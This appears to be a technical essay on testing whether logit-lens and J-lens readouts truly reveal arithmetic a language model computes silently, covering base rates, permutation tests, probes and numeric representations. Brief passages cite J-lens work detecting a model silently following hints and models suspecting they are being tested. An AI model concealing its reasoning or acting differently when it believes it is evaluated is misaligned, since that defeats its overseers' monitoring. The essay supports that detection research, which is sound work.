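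A wrong number is most likely to pass by chance when the answer is small. If three different one-digit numbers reach first place at some point in a trial, a one-digit target picked at random has a 30% chance of being among them, because there are only ten one-digit numbers. A target picked at random from 0 to 999 has a 0.3% chance.

The base rate also depends on how the answers are distributed. Let $q(v)$ be the share of problems whose answer is $v$, and $r(v)$ the share of trials in which the lens shows $v$, whatever the problem. If the readouts have nothing to do with the answers, the expected hit rate is

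$$\sum_v q(v)\,r(v)$$

There are 36 ways to subtract one number from a larger one using the numbers 1 to 9. Eight of them give 1, and one gives 8. A lens that always showed "one" would be right on 22% of these problems without reading anything about them, while a lens that always showed "eight" would be right on 3%.

Longer answers are much less likely to match by chance. Yan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct addition problems with three-digit answers, which could take 800 values, from 200 to 999. If the logit lens had shown a random one of these values at each of the 32 layers, the right sum would have appeared at least once on only about 4% of the problems.

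### Common tokens

A token can also rank high because it is common. In September 2026, a self-described beginner found this problem while comparing the J-lens with the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models. In GPT-2, the last step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's score, regardless of the hidden state. This amount tends to be larger for common tokens. It had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, which the researcher estimated from a sample of 300,000 tokens.

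The researcher measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. At the first layer, subtracting the constant worsened the median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the apparent success at that layer therefore came from the constant, which contains no information about the prompt.

In another test, the researcher set all but the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix to zero. The full J-lens had scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smaller model, but this thresholded version scored better at seven. The improvement was spurious, because only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens like these are often the next token in ordinary text, so a lens can score well without using any information from the prompt.

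This is one beginner's work on very small models, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence of how the two lenses compare on a modern model. The warning about frequency applies more widely, and a researcher can easily check for the problem by listing which tokens rank first across many unrelated prompts.

Similar problems occur in larger models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that a small set of words kept appearing near the top of their template lens on transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the vocabulary, which worked, but they admit this is not a principled solution.

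In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests another possible advantage for common tokens. Their rows in the unembedding matrix may be slightly longer, which would make their scores vary more from one hidden state to the next. A rule that uses only the top of the ranking would then favour them, because their scores would reach extreme values more often. Nanda offers this as a possible reason English words outrank their foreign equivalents, but it could apply to numbers too. Small and round numbers are common in ordinary text, so 10 probably has a higher base rate than 87.

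Nanda expects the J-lens to produce various false positives and would like more data on how often it does. A comment on the review reports one such test, though not on arithmetic. The commenter used a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, while a simple method based on word frequencies in the text scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test didn't show that the lens was better than reading the text. A comparable check for arithmetic would measure how well someone could guess the target from the numbers in the prompt.

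### Numbers copied from the prompt

The numbers in the prompt are especially likely to appear in a lens, as they did in GPT-NeoX-20B, because a model can copy them without calculating. If one of them equals the target, its appearance counts as a hit even if the model has done no arithmetic.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) measured how often small models copy a wrong number into their final answers. Liu took the models' written working for school-level word problems they had solved correctly. After the step that gave the correct answer, Liu inserted a wrong number, phrased as an answer, and had the model write its final answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B both wrote the wrong number about 95% of the time when it was one away from the correct answer, and 87% to 88% of the time when it was random.

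The wording around the number made a large difference.

| How the wrong number appeared | Qwen2.5-1.5B copied it | Llama-3.2-1B copied it |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

Most prompts in lens experiments don't present a wrong number as the answer, so the last two rows are more relevant. Copying also varies between models. Gemma-2-2B copied the wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where it could handle the inserted text. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B copied it about 10% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B between 5% and 32%. Liu tested only two models of this size and calls these results preliminary.

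Copying can also hide a model's ability to calculate the answer itself. When Liu left the earlier steps correct but replaced the final number with a wrong one, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right answer only 8% of the time. When Liu cut the text off before the final number, it was right 40% of the time.

These experiments measured written answers, not lens readouts, and the two are only sure to agree at the last layer. We don't know how much earlier a copied number would appear in the readouts, or how often one appears in the middle layers and then disappears.

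Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing expressions whose intermediate values and answers don't appear in the prompt. Two suitable examples are (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which produces 21, 42 and 49, and 3² − 2, which produces 9 and 7. An expression such as 5 + 3 − 3 is unsuitable because its answer is also its first number. Worked examples at the start of a prompt need the same check, since the model could copy the answers they contain.

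### Spellings and near misses

Some scoring rules, like the one Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used, accept several forms of a number. A rule that accepted only numerals would have missed the "nine" and "seven" that the J-lens showed while the model silently computed 3² − 2. But accepting more forms also gives a wrong number more chances to pass.

With $p$ = 0.001 for each form and 300 independent cells, accepting three forms raises the base rate from 26% to 59%. If the rule also accepts the numbers one above and one below the target, nine tokens count and the base rate reaches 93%. The real increase would be smaller, because "11" and "eleven" tend to appear together.

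Accepting word fragments can make the test even more lenient. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues grouped the fragment "twent" under 21, but it fits every number from 20 to 29, so it would be far too generous as a scoring rule.

Whatever forms a researcher accepts for the right number, the wrong numbers in the comparison should get the same allowance.

### How exposed the published results are

| Result | Chances for a wrong number | Other ways to score without calculating |
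|---|---|---|
| Silent sums in Claude: ranked first in any cell | About 275 cells | Small answers such as 7 |
| Silent sums alongside a second task: top five anywhere in the response | Five places in each ranking, over many cells | Small answers such as 7 |
| Intermediate values in Llama 3.2-3B: ranked first or in the top ten | 28 layers | Small targets, copied numbers, several spellings |
| Silent line widths in Opus 4.5: share of top-ranked numbers that are correct | Extra cells don't help, since wrong numbers count against the score | A favourite number close to many of the widths |
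| Three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B-Instruct: ranked first at one position | 32 layers | Few |

For the silent sums in Claude, the any-cell rule is a strict test only if wrong numbers almost never rank first. If the 275 cells were independent, the base rate would stay below 5% only if a wrong number ranked first in fewer than about one cell in 5,400. A rate that low is plausible for most words, but not obviously for "six" in a prompt that contains a sum.

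The 63.6% that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report for Llama 3.2-3B is harder to interpret. Each of their problems contains three numbers from 1 to 9. Suppose the lens showed those three numbers at some layer and nothing else. If the numbers were evenly spread, a random target from 1 to 9 would match at least one of them 30% of the time:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.30$$

Many of the intermediate values were larger than 9, which lowers this figure. But if a value only had to be in the lens's top ten, and most of those places were filled with digits, nearly every one-digit target would pass too. The base rate could be anywhere from a few percent to a large part of the 63.6%, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

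The 21 and 42 in Opus 4.5 would be harder to get by chance. They have two digits, they aren't in the prompt, and the researchers read them at a single position. Suppose, as a harsh test, that the lens had shown a random two-digit number at each of the 25 layers. Both values would have appeared about 6% of the time, and in the right order about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the researchers picked the problem before seeing the readouts, but their patching experiment also supports the sequence.

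### What a baseline near zero rules out

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the models only to copy the sentence, the hit rate was about zero. So "seven" can't have ranked high merely because it is a common token or because the rule searches many cells.

The baseline can't rule out effects that occur only when the prompt contains arithmetic. A lens might show every digit from 0 to 9 somewhere in the response whenever the model has read an arithmetic expression. It would score 0% on the copying-only prompt and 100% on 3² − 2, but would contain no information about the answer. We would therefore see a low baseline and a high hit rate even if the lens showed some small number rather than this problem's answer.

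Other patterns in the results don't establish whether a wrong number would pass as often. The hit rate tended to rise with model size, but a larger model might represent the arithmetic task more strongly, which could raise the scores of all the digits. The rate fell when the prompt described the sum as irrelevant, but that could lower all the scores in the same way.

The order of the numbers in the published example is better evidence. If the lens had shown two different digits at random, the chance of "nine" followed by "seven" would have been only 1 in 90. However, the researchers chose which example to display.

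A better baseline would keep the expression in the prompt and score a different number. Gurnee and colleagues do something similar when they use the J-lens to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. They subtract the average log-probability of 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", from the average for "fictional" and "simulation". For 3² − 2, the comparison words should be small numbers that appear in neither the expression nor its working, such as 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the prompt raised the scores of all digits equally, the difference would be about zero.

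Comparing the right answer with a few fixed wrong numbers could still mislead, since "seven" may be a more common token than "six". Scoring each readout against the answers to other problems in the set avoids this, because each answer is then right for some problems and wrong for the rest.

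## How does a permutation test separate a readout from chance?

A permutation test keeps every lens readout fixed and shuffles the answers among the problems. If the readouts match their own problems' answers more often than they match the shuffled answers, they contain information about those particular problems. If they match both equally often, chance explains even a high hit rate.

### The procedure

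1. Run the model on every problem and store the lens's ranking in every cell.
2. Score each readout against its own problem's answer and count the hits.
3. Shuffle the answers between problems and score the same readouts again with the same rule.
4. Repeat step 3 $B$ times, and let $b$ be the number of shuffles that get at least as many hits as the true pairing.
5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

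A small p-value means that random pairings would rarely score as well as the true one. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the true pairing is one of the possible pairings, so with 999 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/1,000. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) notes the same limit for a test of whether a model has trained on a benchmark. That test is slow because every shuffle requires running the model again. A lens test only has to look up stored rankings, so 10,000 shuffles take almost no time.

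In this example with three problems, each row lists the numbers that the lens ranks first in at least one cell, and the last three columns show which answers would count as hits.

| Problem | Lens shows | 7 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3² − 2 = 7 | 9, 7, 1 | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 | 6, 8, 1 | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| 9 − 2 × 4 = 1 | 8, 1 | Miss | Hit | Hit |

There are six ways to pair the answers with the problems. The true pairing scores three out of three, but so does one other, which gives 1 to the second problem and 8 to the third. When there are few enough pairings to try them all, p is the share that score at least as well as the true one, which is 2/6 here. The average pairing scores two out of three, so the base rate is 67%, and a perfect hit rate is weak evidence.

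The sources of a high base rate don't have to be estimated separately, because they raise the shuffled scores too, as the table also shows. A lenient any-cell rule gives a wrong answer as many cells to score in as the right one. A token that ranks first on every problem, like the 1 in this example, scores a hit on whichever problem the shuffle assigns it to. Shuffling also keeps the same list of answers, so if a third of the problems have the answer 1, a third still do after every shuffle.

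### A high score that means nothing, and a low one that means something

Suppose a lens shows 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 on every one of 20 problems, and each number from 0 to 9 is the answer to two of them. The lens scores a hit on the ten problems whose answer is one of those five numbers, which is 50%. Shuffling the answers can change which ten problems are hits but not how many, because the lens shows the same five numbers on every problem. Every shuffle therefore also scores 50%, so $b = B$ and p = 1.

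The thresholded J-lens in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* had a similar fault, as it showed almost nothing but filler tokens. Shuffling the correct next tokens between prompts would probably have revealed this, because such a lens should score nearly as well when the tokens come from other prompts. The test works for both hits and ranks, as long as the researcher compares the same statistic, such as the median rank, before and after each shuffle.

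Now suppose that the lens still shows the same five numbers on every problem, but also shows the right answer on six of the ten problems it had missed. Its score rises to 80%. The shuffled scores average only 53%, because the six extra numbers rarely land on a matching answer. The gap between the two scores comes from the six extra hits, since the five constant numbers contribute 50% to both.

A permutation test can give a low p-value with only a few problems if their answers are all different. Suppose a lens shows only the right answer on each of five problems, and the five answers are distinct. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the readouts with the answers, and only the true pairing gets all five right, so p = 1/120, or about 0.008. If all five answers were 7, every shuffle would match the true pairing and p would be 1. The lens might still be reading the answer, but the test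 couldn't distinguish it from a lens that always shows 7.

### Which answers to swap

An unrestricted shuffle tests whether the readouts contain any information about the answers, which may be less than a researcher wants to show. A lens that only showed larger numbers for larger operands would still match the true answers better than the shuffled ones, because many shuffles would pair a readout full of two-digit numbers with a three-digit answer. To test whether the lens shows the answer itself, researchers can shuffle only among problems with answers of similar size, for example by shuffling answers in the twenties separately from those in the thirties.

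*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a comparable control outside lens research. It reassigns a model's chosen words between prompts while keeping the overall list of words the same. The reassignment must give half of the prompts a different word and preserve, at each level of difficulty, how often the model's choices differ from its parent model's. Word frequency and difficulty therefore cannot explain a difference between the real choices and the reassigned ones.

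Restrictions reduce the number of possible pairings. If the five problems with distinct answers fall into one group of two and one of three, only 2 × 6 = 12 pairings remain. Even a perfect lens would then have p = 1/12, or about 0.083, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Numbers in the prompt can bias the test in either direction. If a problem's answer is also one of its operands, as in 5 + 3 − 3, copying an operand can raise the score for the true pairing, so researchers should drop the problem. If a shuffle gives a problem an answer that is one of its operands, copying raises the shuffled score instead and makes a real effect harder to detect, so researchers should exclude these pairings too.

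The same applies to intermediate values. In the three-problem example, the lens may show 8 for 9 − 2 × 4 because the model has multiplied 2 by 4. If a shuffle gives this problem the answer 8, it scores a hit that comes from the model's correct arithmetic. Two of the six pairings do this, and excluding them lowers p from 2/6 to 1/4.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose 50 trials use 3² − 2 and 50 use 2 × 4 − 3, each with a different sentence to copy. The lens shows only "seven" on every trial in the first set and only "five" on every trial in the second. If researchers shuffle the 100 answers individually, nearly every shuffle scores close to 50% and p is tiny. But the model has solved only two different sums, and some quirk of each expression could have produced its number every time. Each shuffle should therefore give the same answer to all trials that share an expression.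 The two answers can then be paired with the two expressions in only two ways, so p can't be lower than 1/2.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies this principle to classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. Its examples come in groups that share a scenario. Each of its 1,000 permutations reassigns the four possible labels in the same way for every example in a group, but independently for each group. For mental arithmetic, this means that adding expressions improves the test far more than adding sentences for the same expressions.

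### Choosing the layers and positions

To keep the test valid, researchers can either search every cell and repeat the whole search in each shuffle, as in the any-cell rule, or choose the cells using one set of problems and run the test on another.

Researchers can't pick the cell that scores best on the true answers and then run the shuffles on that cell alone. If 275 independent cells contained no information, the best of them would still have an average p-value of about 1/276, or 0.004, purely because it was the best of so many.

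*Excess Separability* (2026) describes two versions of a permutation test that uses probes to find out whether a model has seen a benchmark before. One version takes the layer where the probe most exceeds a baseline built from superficial features, and repeats this search in every shuffle. The final version uses a single statistic specified in advance, so it needs no correction for searching across layers.

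*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes its range of J-lens layers from Anthropic's earlier work, so the choice of layers doesn't depend on the study's own labels. But it evaluates the lens at 11 points across the input, reasoning and output, so anyone who reports only the best point would still have to account for having picked it from 11.

For silent sums, fixing the token position in advance is riskier than fixing the layers, because the answer moved from "ook" to "on" when Sonnet 4.5 had a second silent task. I would fix a range of layers and search every position in the copied sentence, repeating the search for each shuffle. The base rate would be higher than for a single position, but the test would account for that.

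### How many problems the test needs

A large p-value doesn't show that the readout is at chance, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size.

The table gives the approximate number of problems needed for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. These numbers are based on the normal approximation and the assumption that the problems are independent.

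| Base rate | True hit rate | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 10% | 15% | 250 |
| 50% | 60% | 150 |
| 50% | 55% | 620 |

An experiment with a lenient scoring rule needs more problems, even when the permutation test handles the rule correctly. If searching every cell raises the base rate from 10% to 50%, detecting the same ten-point improvement takes about twice as many problems.

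*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shows how a small experiment can mislead. It trained probes on models of brain recordings and shuffled the patients' diagnoses. The probe scored 0.670 at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, while the shuffles averaged 0.517. But the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, so p was 0.099, which leaves open whether the probe could distinguish the diseases.

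With enough problems, even a trivial effect produces a small p-value. If the base rate is 50%, a hit rate of 52% on 10,000 problems would almost certainly exceed the rates from all 999 shuffles, but the lens would be nearly useless for reading any particular sum. Researchers should report the hit rate and the average shuffled rate along with p.

### Checking that the test can succeed

A readout could also score at chance because of a mistake in the code. The program might apply the wrong normalisation, or look for "7" when the model's token includes a space before the digit. A positive control checks for such mistakes by running the same test on a case where the answer should be detectable.

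The easiest control is the final layer at the answer position, where a working lens has to reproduce the model's output. In *JLence*, both lenses matched the model's top token there 100% of the time. This checks the normalisation and the unembedding matrix, but not whether the J-lens has the right matrix at an intermediate layer. *JLence* therefore also nudged the hidden states and compared the measured effects with those the Jacobian predicts. The two agreed to within about 2%. On Gemma-2-9B they initially differed by 7% because the nudge was so small that it caused rounding errors in the check. A larger nudge reduced the difference to 0.5%.

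In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda recommends testing any new lens on Anthropic's evaluation sets and reading some of the results by hand, particularly if a coding agent wrote the software. Nanda's team found that an agent could reproduce the lens well from the paper, but making sure it had implemented the evaluations correctly was harder.

For silent sums, a better positive control would use the same expressions in ordinary prompts, such as "3² − 2 =". Researchers would read the same intermediate layers at the answer position and apply the same scoring rule and shuffles. They should leave out the last few layers, where any lens would find the answer. If the test can't find 7 just before the model writes it, researchers can't conclude anything about the copying task from a failure to find 7 there.

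Another control is to ask the model to think of citrus fruits, which requires no calculation, while it copies the sentence. If "orange" scores higher than its shuffles but "seven" doesn't, the lens can detect at least some unwritten content under these conditions, and the problem is more specific to the sum.

### Probes need another control

Because a probe learns from the labels, a permutation test has to retrain it after each shuffle and repeat any other choice that used the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* does this in one of its tests by selecting the classifier's settings again for every permutation. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles of a linear probe across 24 layers would take only seconds on a laptop, since most of the calculation doesn't depend on the labels.

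But a probe that adds the operands itself can also do well on the true sums and badly on shuffled ones, because shuffling breaks the connection between the sums and the operands. The early probe that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained would probably pass a permutation test for this reason.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) address a related problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn to predict the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned the task itself instead of finding the result in the model.

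Random labels don't fully show whether the model or the probe did the addition. A linear probe can add two operands but can't easily memorise a random number for every pair, so it would do much better on the real sums than on random labels even if it did all the adding. I think a better control is a sum that the model has no reason to calculate. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a researcher could train one probe to predict 4 + 17 and another to predict 17 + 7. If both work equally well, the probes are probably doing the addition. If the probe for 4 + 17 improves sharply at some layer and the other doesn't, it is more likely that the model calculated 4 + 17 itself.

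### A lens test that reported a result at chance

One published control for the J-lens was run on hint-following, not arithmetic. It comes from the comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that reported a score of 0.746 for detecting whether Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The commenter used a publicly released lens and pre-registered the evaluation, fixing the analysis before seeing the results.

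For the control, the commenter used versions of the same inputs without the hint, but kept the labels from the hinted versions. Since these inputs contained no hint to follow, a lens that scored well on them would be producing false positives. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this "at chance" and concludes that the lens didn't find concealment where there was none.

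The comment doesn't define chance or name the measure, but the scores look like AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores are AUCs, the whole interval lies above chance, and the lens did predict the labels slightly better than guessing.

The model may follow hints more often on hard questions. The copied label would then be related to the question's difficulty, and a lens that showed words such as "unsure" could partly predict the label without any hint. This could explain the result even if the lens found no concealment in ordinary text. If so, 0.591 is a useful estimate of how much the questions alone reveal, and the lens's advantage on the real inputs is about 0.155 when measured from there, compared with 0.246 when measured from 0.5.

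Shuffling the labels between questions would help establish the chance score here, because it would break the link with difficulty that the commenter's control preserves. The shuffled score may not be 0.5. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports 512 shuffles for each of four analyses. The average AUC was within 0.0014 of 0.5 in three of them, but it was 0.436 in the fourth.

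The commenter also reports that the lens still found a signal without the model's written reasoning. It scored 0.620 without the reasoning and 0.59 after a random cut of the same length. But both scores fall inside the interval for inputs with no hint, so the remaining signal may come only from information in the questions.

### No shuffled test for arithmetic

No published lens test of mental arithmetic appears to have used shuffled targets. This matters little for the three-digit additions that Yan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because the right sum always reached first place and a random sum rarely would have. Shuffling the targets would therefore almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value.

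The permutation test matters more for the 63.6% hit rate that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found for intermediate values in Llama 3.2-3B. Their 4,401 problems give it plenty of statistical power. If they stored the full rankings, they could rescore their readouts without rerunning the model. Before rescoring, they would need to remove the problems whose intermediate value is also an operand or the final answer, then shuffle the remaining intermediate values among problems of similar size.

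For Claude's silent arithmetic, the permutation test's result would depend on how many different expressions the trials used, because trials that share an expression have to be shuffled as a unit. Anthropic has released its lens code and experiment prompts, so other researchers can run the test on open models. Only Anthropic can run it on Claude, because no one else has access to Claude's hidden states.

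## Why might a readout stay at chance when the model can do the sum?

A lens shows a number only if the number is present in the cells it reads, in a form that matches a vocabulary token. A model can do a sum correctly without meeting either condition. Its tokenizer may have no token for the number, it may store numbers in a form the lens can't decode, or it may not do the sum at the positions the researcher reads. Until researchers rule out these explanations, a readout at chance is weak evidence that the model did no arithmetic.

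### The number has no token

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Qwen, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B have number tokens only for the ten digits, so a lens on these models can't rank 21, which takes two tokens.

Combining the digits' scores is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the J-lens's scores over the tokens of longer words, which didn't help. Averaging would also lose the order of a number's digits, so 21 and 12 would always get the same score.

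A model that splits numbers into several tokens can still hold a whole number at one position. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and trained probes on the hidden state at each number's last token. In Mistral, the last token of 375 is "5". Yet the probes recovered every digit of a number 92% of the time, averaged over all but the earliest layers, so attention must have brought the other digits to that position. The model had read these numbers, and a number it has calculated may be represented differently.

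Researchers can test whether the tokenizer is the cause by comparing results of different lengths. One-digit numbers such as 7 have their own token in all of these models. If Qwen's readouts beat the shuffled readouts for results from 0 to 9 but stay at chance for larger results, the tokenizer is the likely cause. Larger results may also come from harder sums, so researchers should repeat the comparison on Llama 3, whose tokenizer would not cause such a gap. If even one-digit results stay at chance on Qwen, the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. The same comparison would help explain why Nanda's arithmetic test failed on a Qwen model.

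### The model stores numbers on circles

Even a number with its own token may be stored in directions that have little to do with that token. Levy and Geva began with Llama 3 8B's addition mistakes. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a language model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 additions of seven numbers, most of Llama's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model stored a sum as one slightly noisy quantity, it should mostly miss by small amounts.

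They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, where the digit $d$ sits at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

The probes place each digit on its own circle, with 36 degrees between consecutive digits and 9 next to 0. For the number 21, the tens digit is at 72 degrees and the units digit at 36. On Llama, these probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time, while probes that put the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Of the other bases tested, from 2 to 14, base 5 reached 67% and none of the rest exceeded 16%.

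Researchers tested whether Llama uses these circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7 should turn it into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. An earlier method that treats a number as a position on a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the model uses the circles, but it probably also stores the number in other ways or passes some of the information on before layer 3.

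### Adding by turning dials

That experiment concerns a number in the prompt. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum it has just calculated. The research, led from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that at layer 18 of the last token the model represents the sum as six waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each wave works like a dial that makes a full turn every time the number grows by one period. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on every dial and dropping any full turns:

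| Period | Angle for 4 | Angle for 17 | Angle for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 144° | 252° | 36° |
| 20 | 72° | 306° | 18° |
| 50 | 28.8° | 122.4° | 151.2° |
| 100 | 14.4° | 61.2° | 75.6° |

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer's MLP, perform much of this computation. They form groups that each calculate the sum for one period. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a related code as a helix because it combines circles with a component that grows linearly with the number.

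Whether a lens can read such a code depends on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Suppose that the row for every number token contained the same six waves, in the same directions that the model uses at layer 18. When the model holds 21, the token for $n$ would then get the score

$$\sum_{T} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(n-21)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ runs over the six periods. The token for 21 would score 6, while those for 22 and 31 would each score about 3.1, so the lens would show 21 clearly. But 121 would also score 6, because every period divides 100 exactly. Feucht and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they inserted a 14 into an addition prompt, which made the model more likely to write both 14 and 114.

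If only the wave with period 10 lined up with the tokens, every number ending in 1 would share the top score. If only the wave with period 100 did, 20 and 22 would score almost as high as 21. If none of them lined up, 21 would rank no higher than chance, although later layers could still turn the waves into the right token.

The best evidence that a sum can be present without making the model write it comes from questions about months. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August, it first calculated 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted the 14 to February. They showed this by moving part of the hidden state between prompts. When they moved it from the months question to an ordinary addition prompt, the model wrote 14. Such transfers produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made the model write a month. When they moved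 the state for "6+8=" into a months question, the model tended to write February, and the transfer did not make it write 14.

This 14 is an intermediate value that the model uses but never writes, like the 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The study didn't apply a lens to it, so we don't know whether a lens would show it. These questions would make a good test, because researchers already know which number to look for and at which layer and position.

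To single out this explanation, a researcher needs a case where the number has a token and the lens stays at chance, but a wave probe finds the number and changing the waves changes the answer. Wave probes have an advantage over linear probes that predict the sum directly, which can succeed by adding two numbers that the model stores separately. A linear probe can't produce the waves of the sum this way, because it can't add the two numbers' angles. If every pair of numbers from 1 to 100 is equally common, no formula that adds a contribution from each number can explain any of the variation in these six waves. So if a linear probe finds the waves of the sum, the model has probably combined the two numbers already.

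A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the model may hold several copies of the number. In an independent blog post, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) reproduced the six periods, then removed the twelve directions that carry them (a sine and a cosine for each) at layer 18. Accuracy on addition fell only from 92% to 86%, and new probes found similar waves in the remaining directions. The post's figures are hard to reconcile, though. On weekday questions, removing the first set of directions lowered accuracy from 69% to 67%, while removing a freshly trained set at the same layer lowered it to about 25%. Yudin also has preliminary evidence that Qwen-2.5-7B has only part of this code, with strong probes only for periods 2 and 100, so results from Llama may not carry over to Qwen.

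### Why the number-word swaps failed

A mismatch between the model's code and its number tokens could also explain why Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of lens directions usually worked for countries but failed in all 48 trials with number words. Swaps succeeded in 34 of the 96 trials with months and animals. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised total successes across all four categories from 76 to 101 of 192 trials.

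In the failed trials, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item, but the answer for the new item often moved up the ranking. The swap had therefore pushed the model the right way, but not far enough. Across the four categories, swaps worked better when the original item's direction was strongly present before the swap, and that direction was weakest for number words.

The researchers suggested that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the part of the hidden state that the J-lens can read, or that its working representation of them may not match their tokens. Either way, a lens could stay at chance on arithmetic that the model does correctly.

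Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives some evidence against the first interpretation, at least for arithmetic in general. At every position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for tokens the model was about to write. This harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its working. So unwritten maths seems to depend on J-lens directions, but those directions might represent words such as "total" or "remaining" rather than numbers.

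The paper's test on facts could help decide between the two readings. The researchers built a vector for each unwritten concept by averaging hidden states, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, although that part held only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the lens directions from changing in response.

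Researchers could do the same with number words. If the remainder changed the answers even with the lens directions held fixed, the model would be using numbers in a form the J-lens misses. They could then check whether the same vector for "seven" works in all four of the experiment's number-word tasks. If it does, the model has a shared representation the lens fails to match. If each task needs its own vector, the first reading is more likely.

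### The model never forms the value

A model might get the right answer by combining many partial rules, without ever forming the number the researcher is looking for. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) calls this a "bag of heuristics" and classifies individual neurons by the results they support. One neuron in layer 30 mainly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05", but its next strongest effects are on 948 and 891. The paper classifies it as supporting results that match the pattern 005 or lie between 4 and 6. No single neuron of this kind determines the answer, but the combined effects of many can give the right number the highest score.

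A model could work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with two separate sets of rules. One set would follow only the last digit. The first sum ends in 1, doubling it gives a number that ends in 2, and adding 7 gives one that ends in 9. The other set would follow the rough size, from about 20 to about 40 to a little under 50. Only 49 fits both, and the model wouldn't have needed to combine "ends in 1" with "about 20" to make 21.

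A lens can sometimes read the sum even when the model computes it with partial rules. If the rules for approximate size and the rules for the last digit both raised the scores of number tokens at the same layer, 21 would score highest, because it is the only number near 20 that ends in 1. The lens would miss it if the model kept the two results in different layers, or in directions unrelated to the tokens.

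Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found partial rules that a lens can read. They applied the J-lens to a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP layer with units that are easier to interpret. One unit responded to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95. It raised the scores of numbers ending in 95 and lowered those of competing numbers. Another responded when both numbers fell in certain ranges, and it raised the scores of their approximate sum. In a model like this, a lens might show a band of plausible numbers before it shows the right one, which would count as a failure under a top-1 rule.

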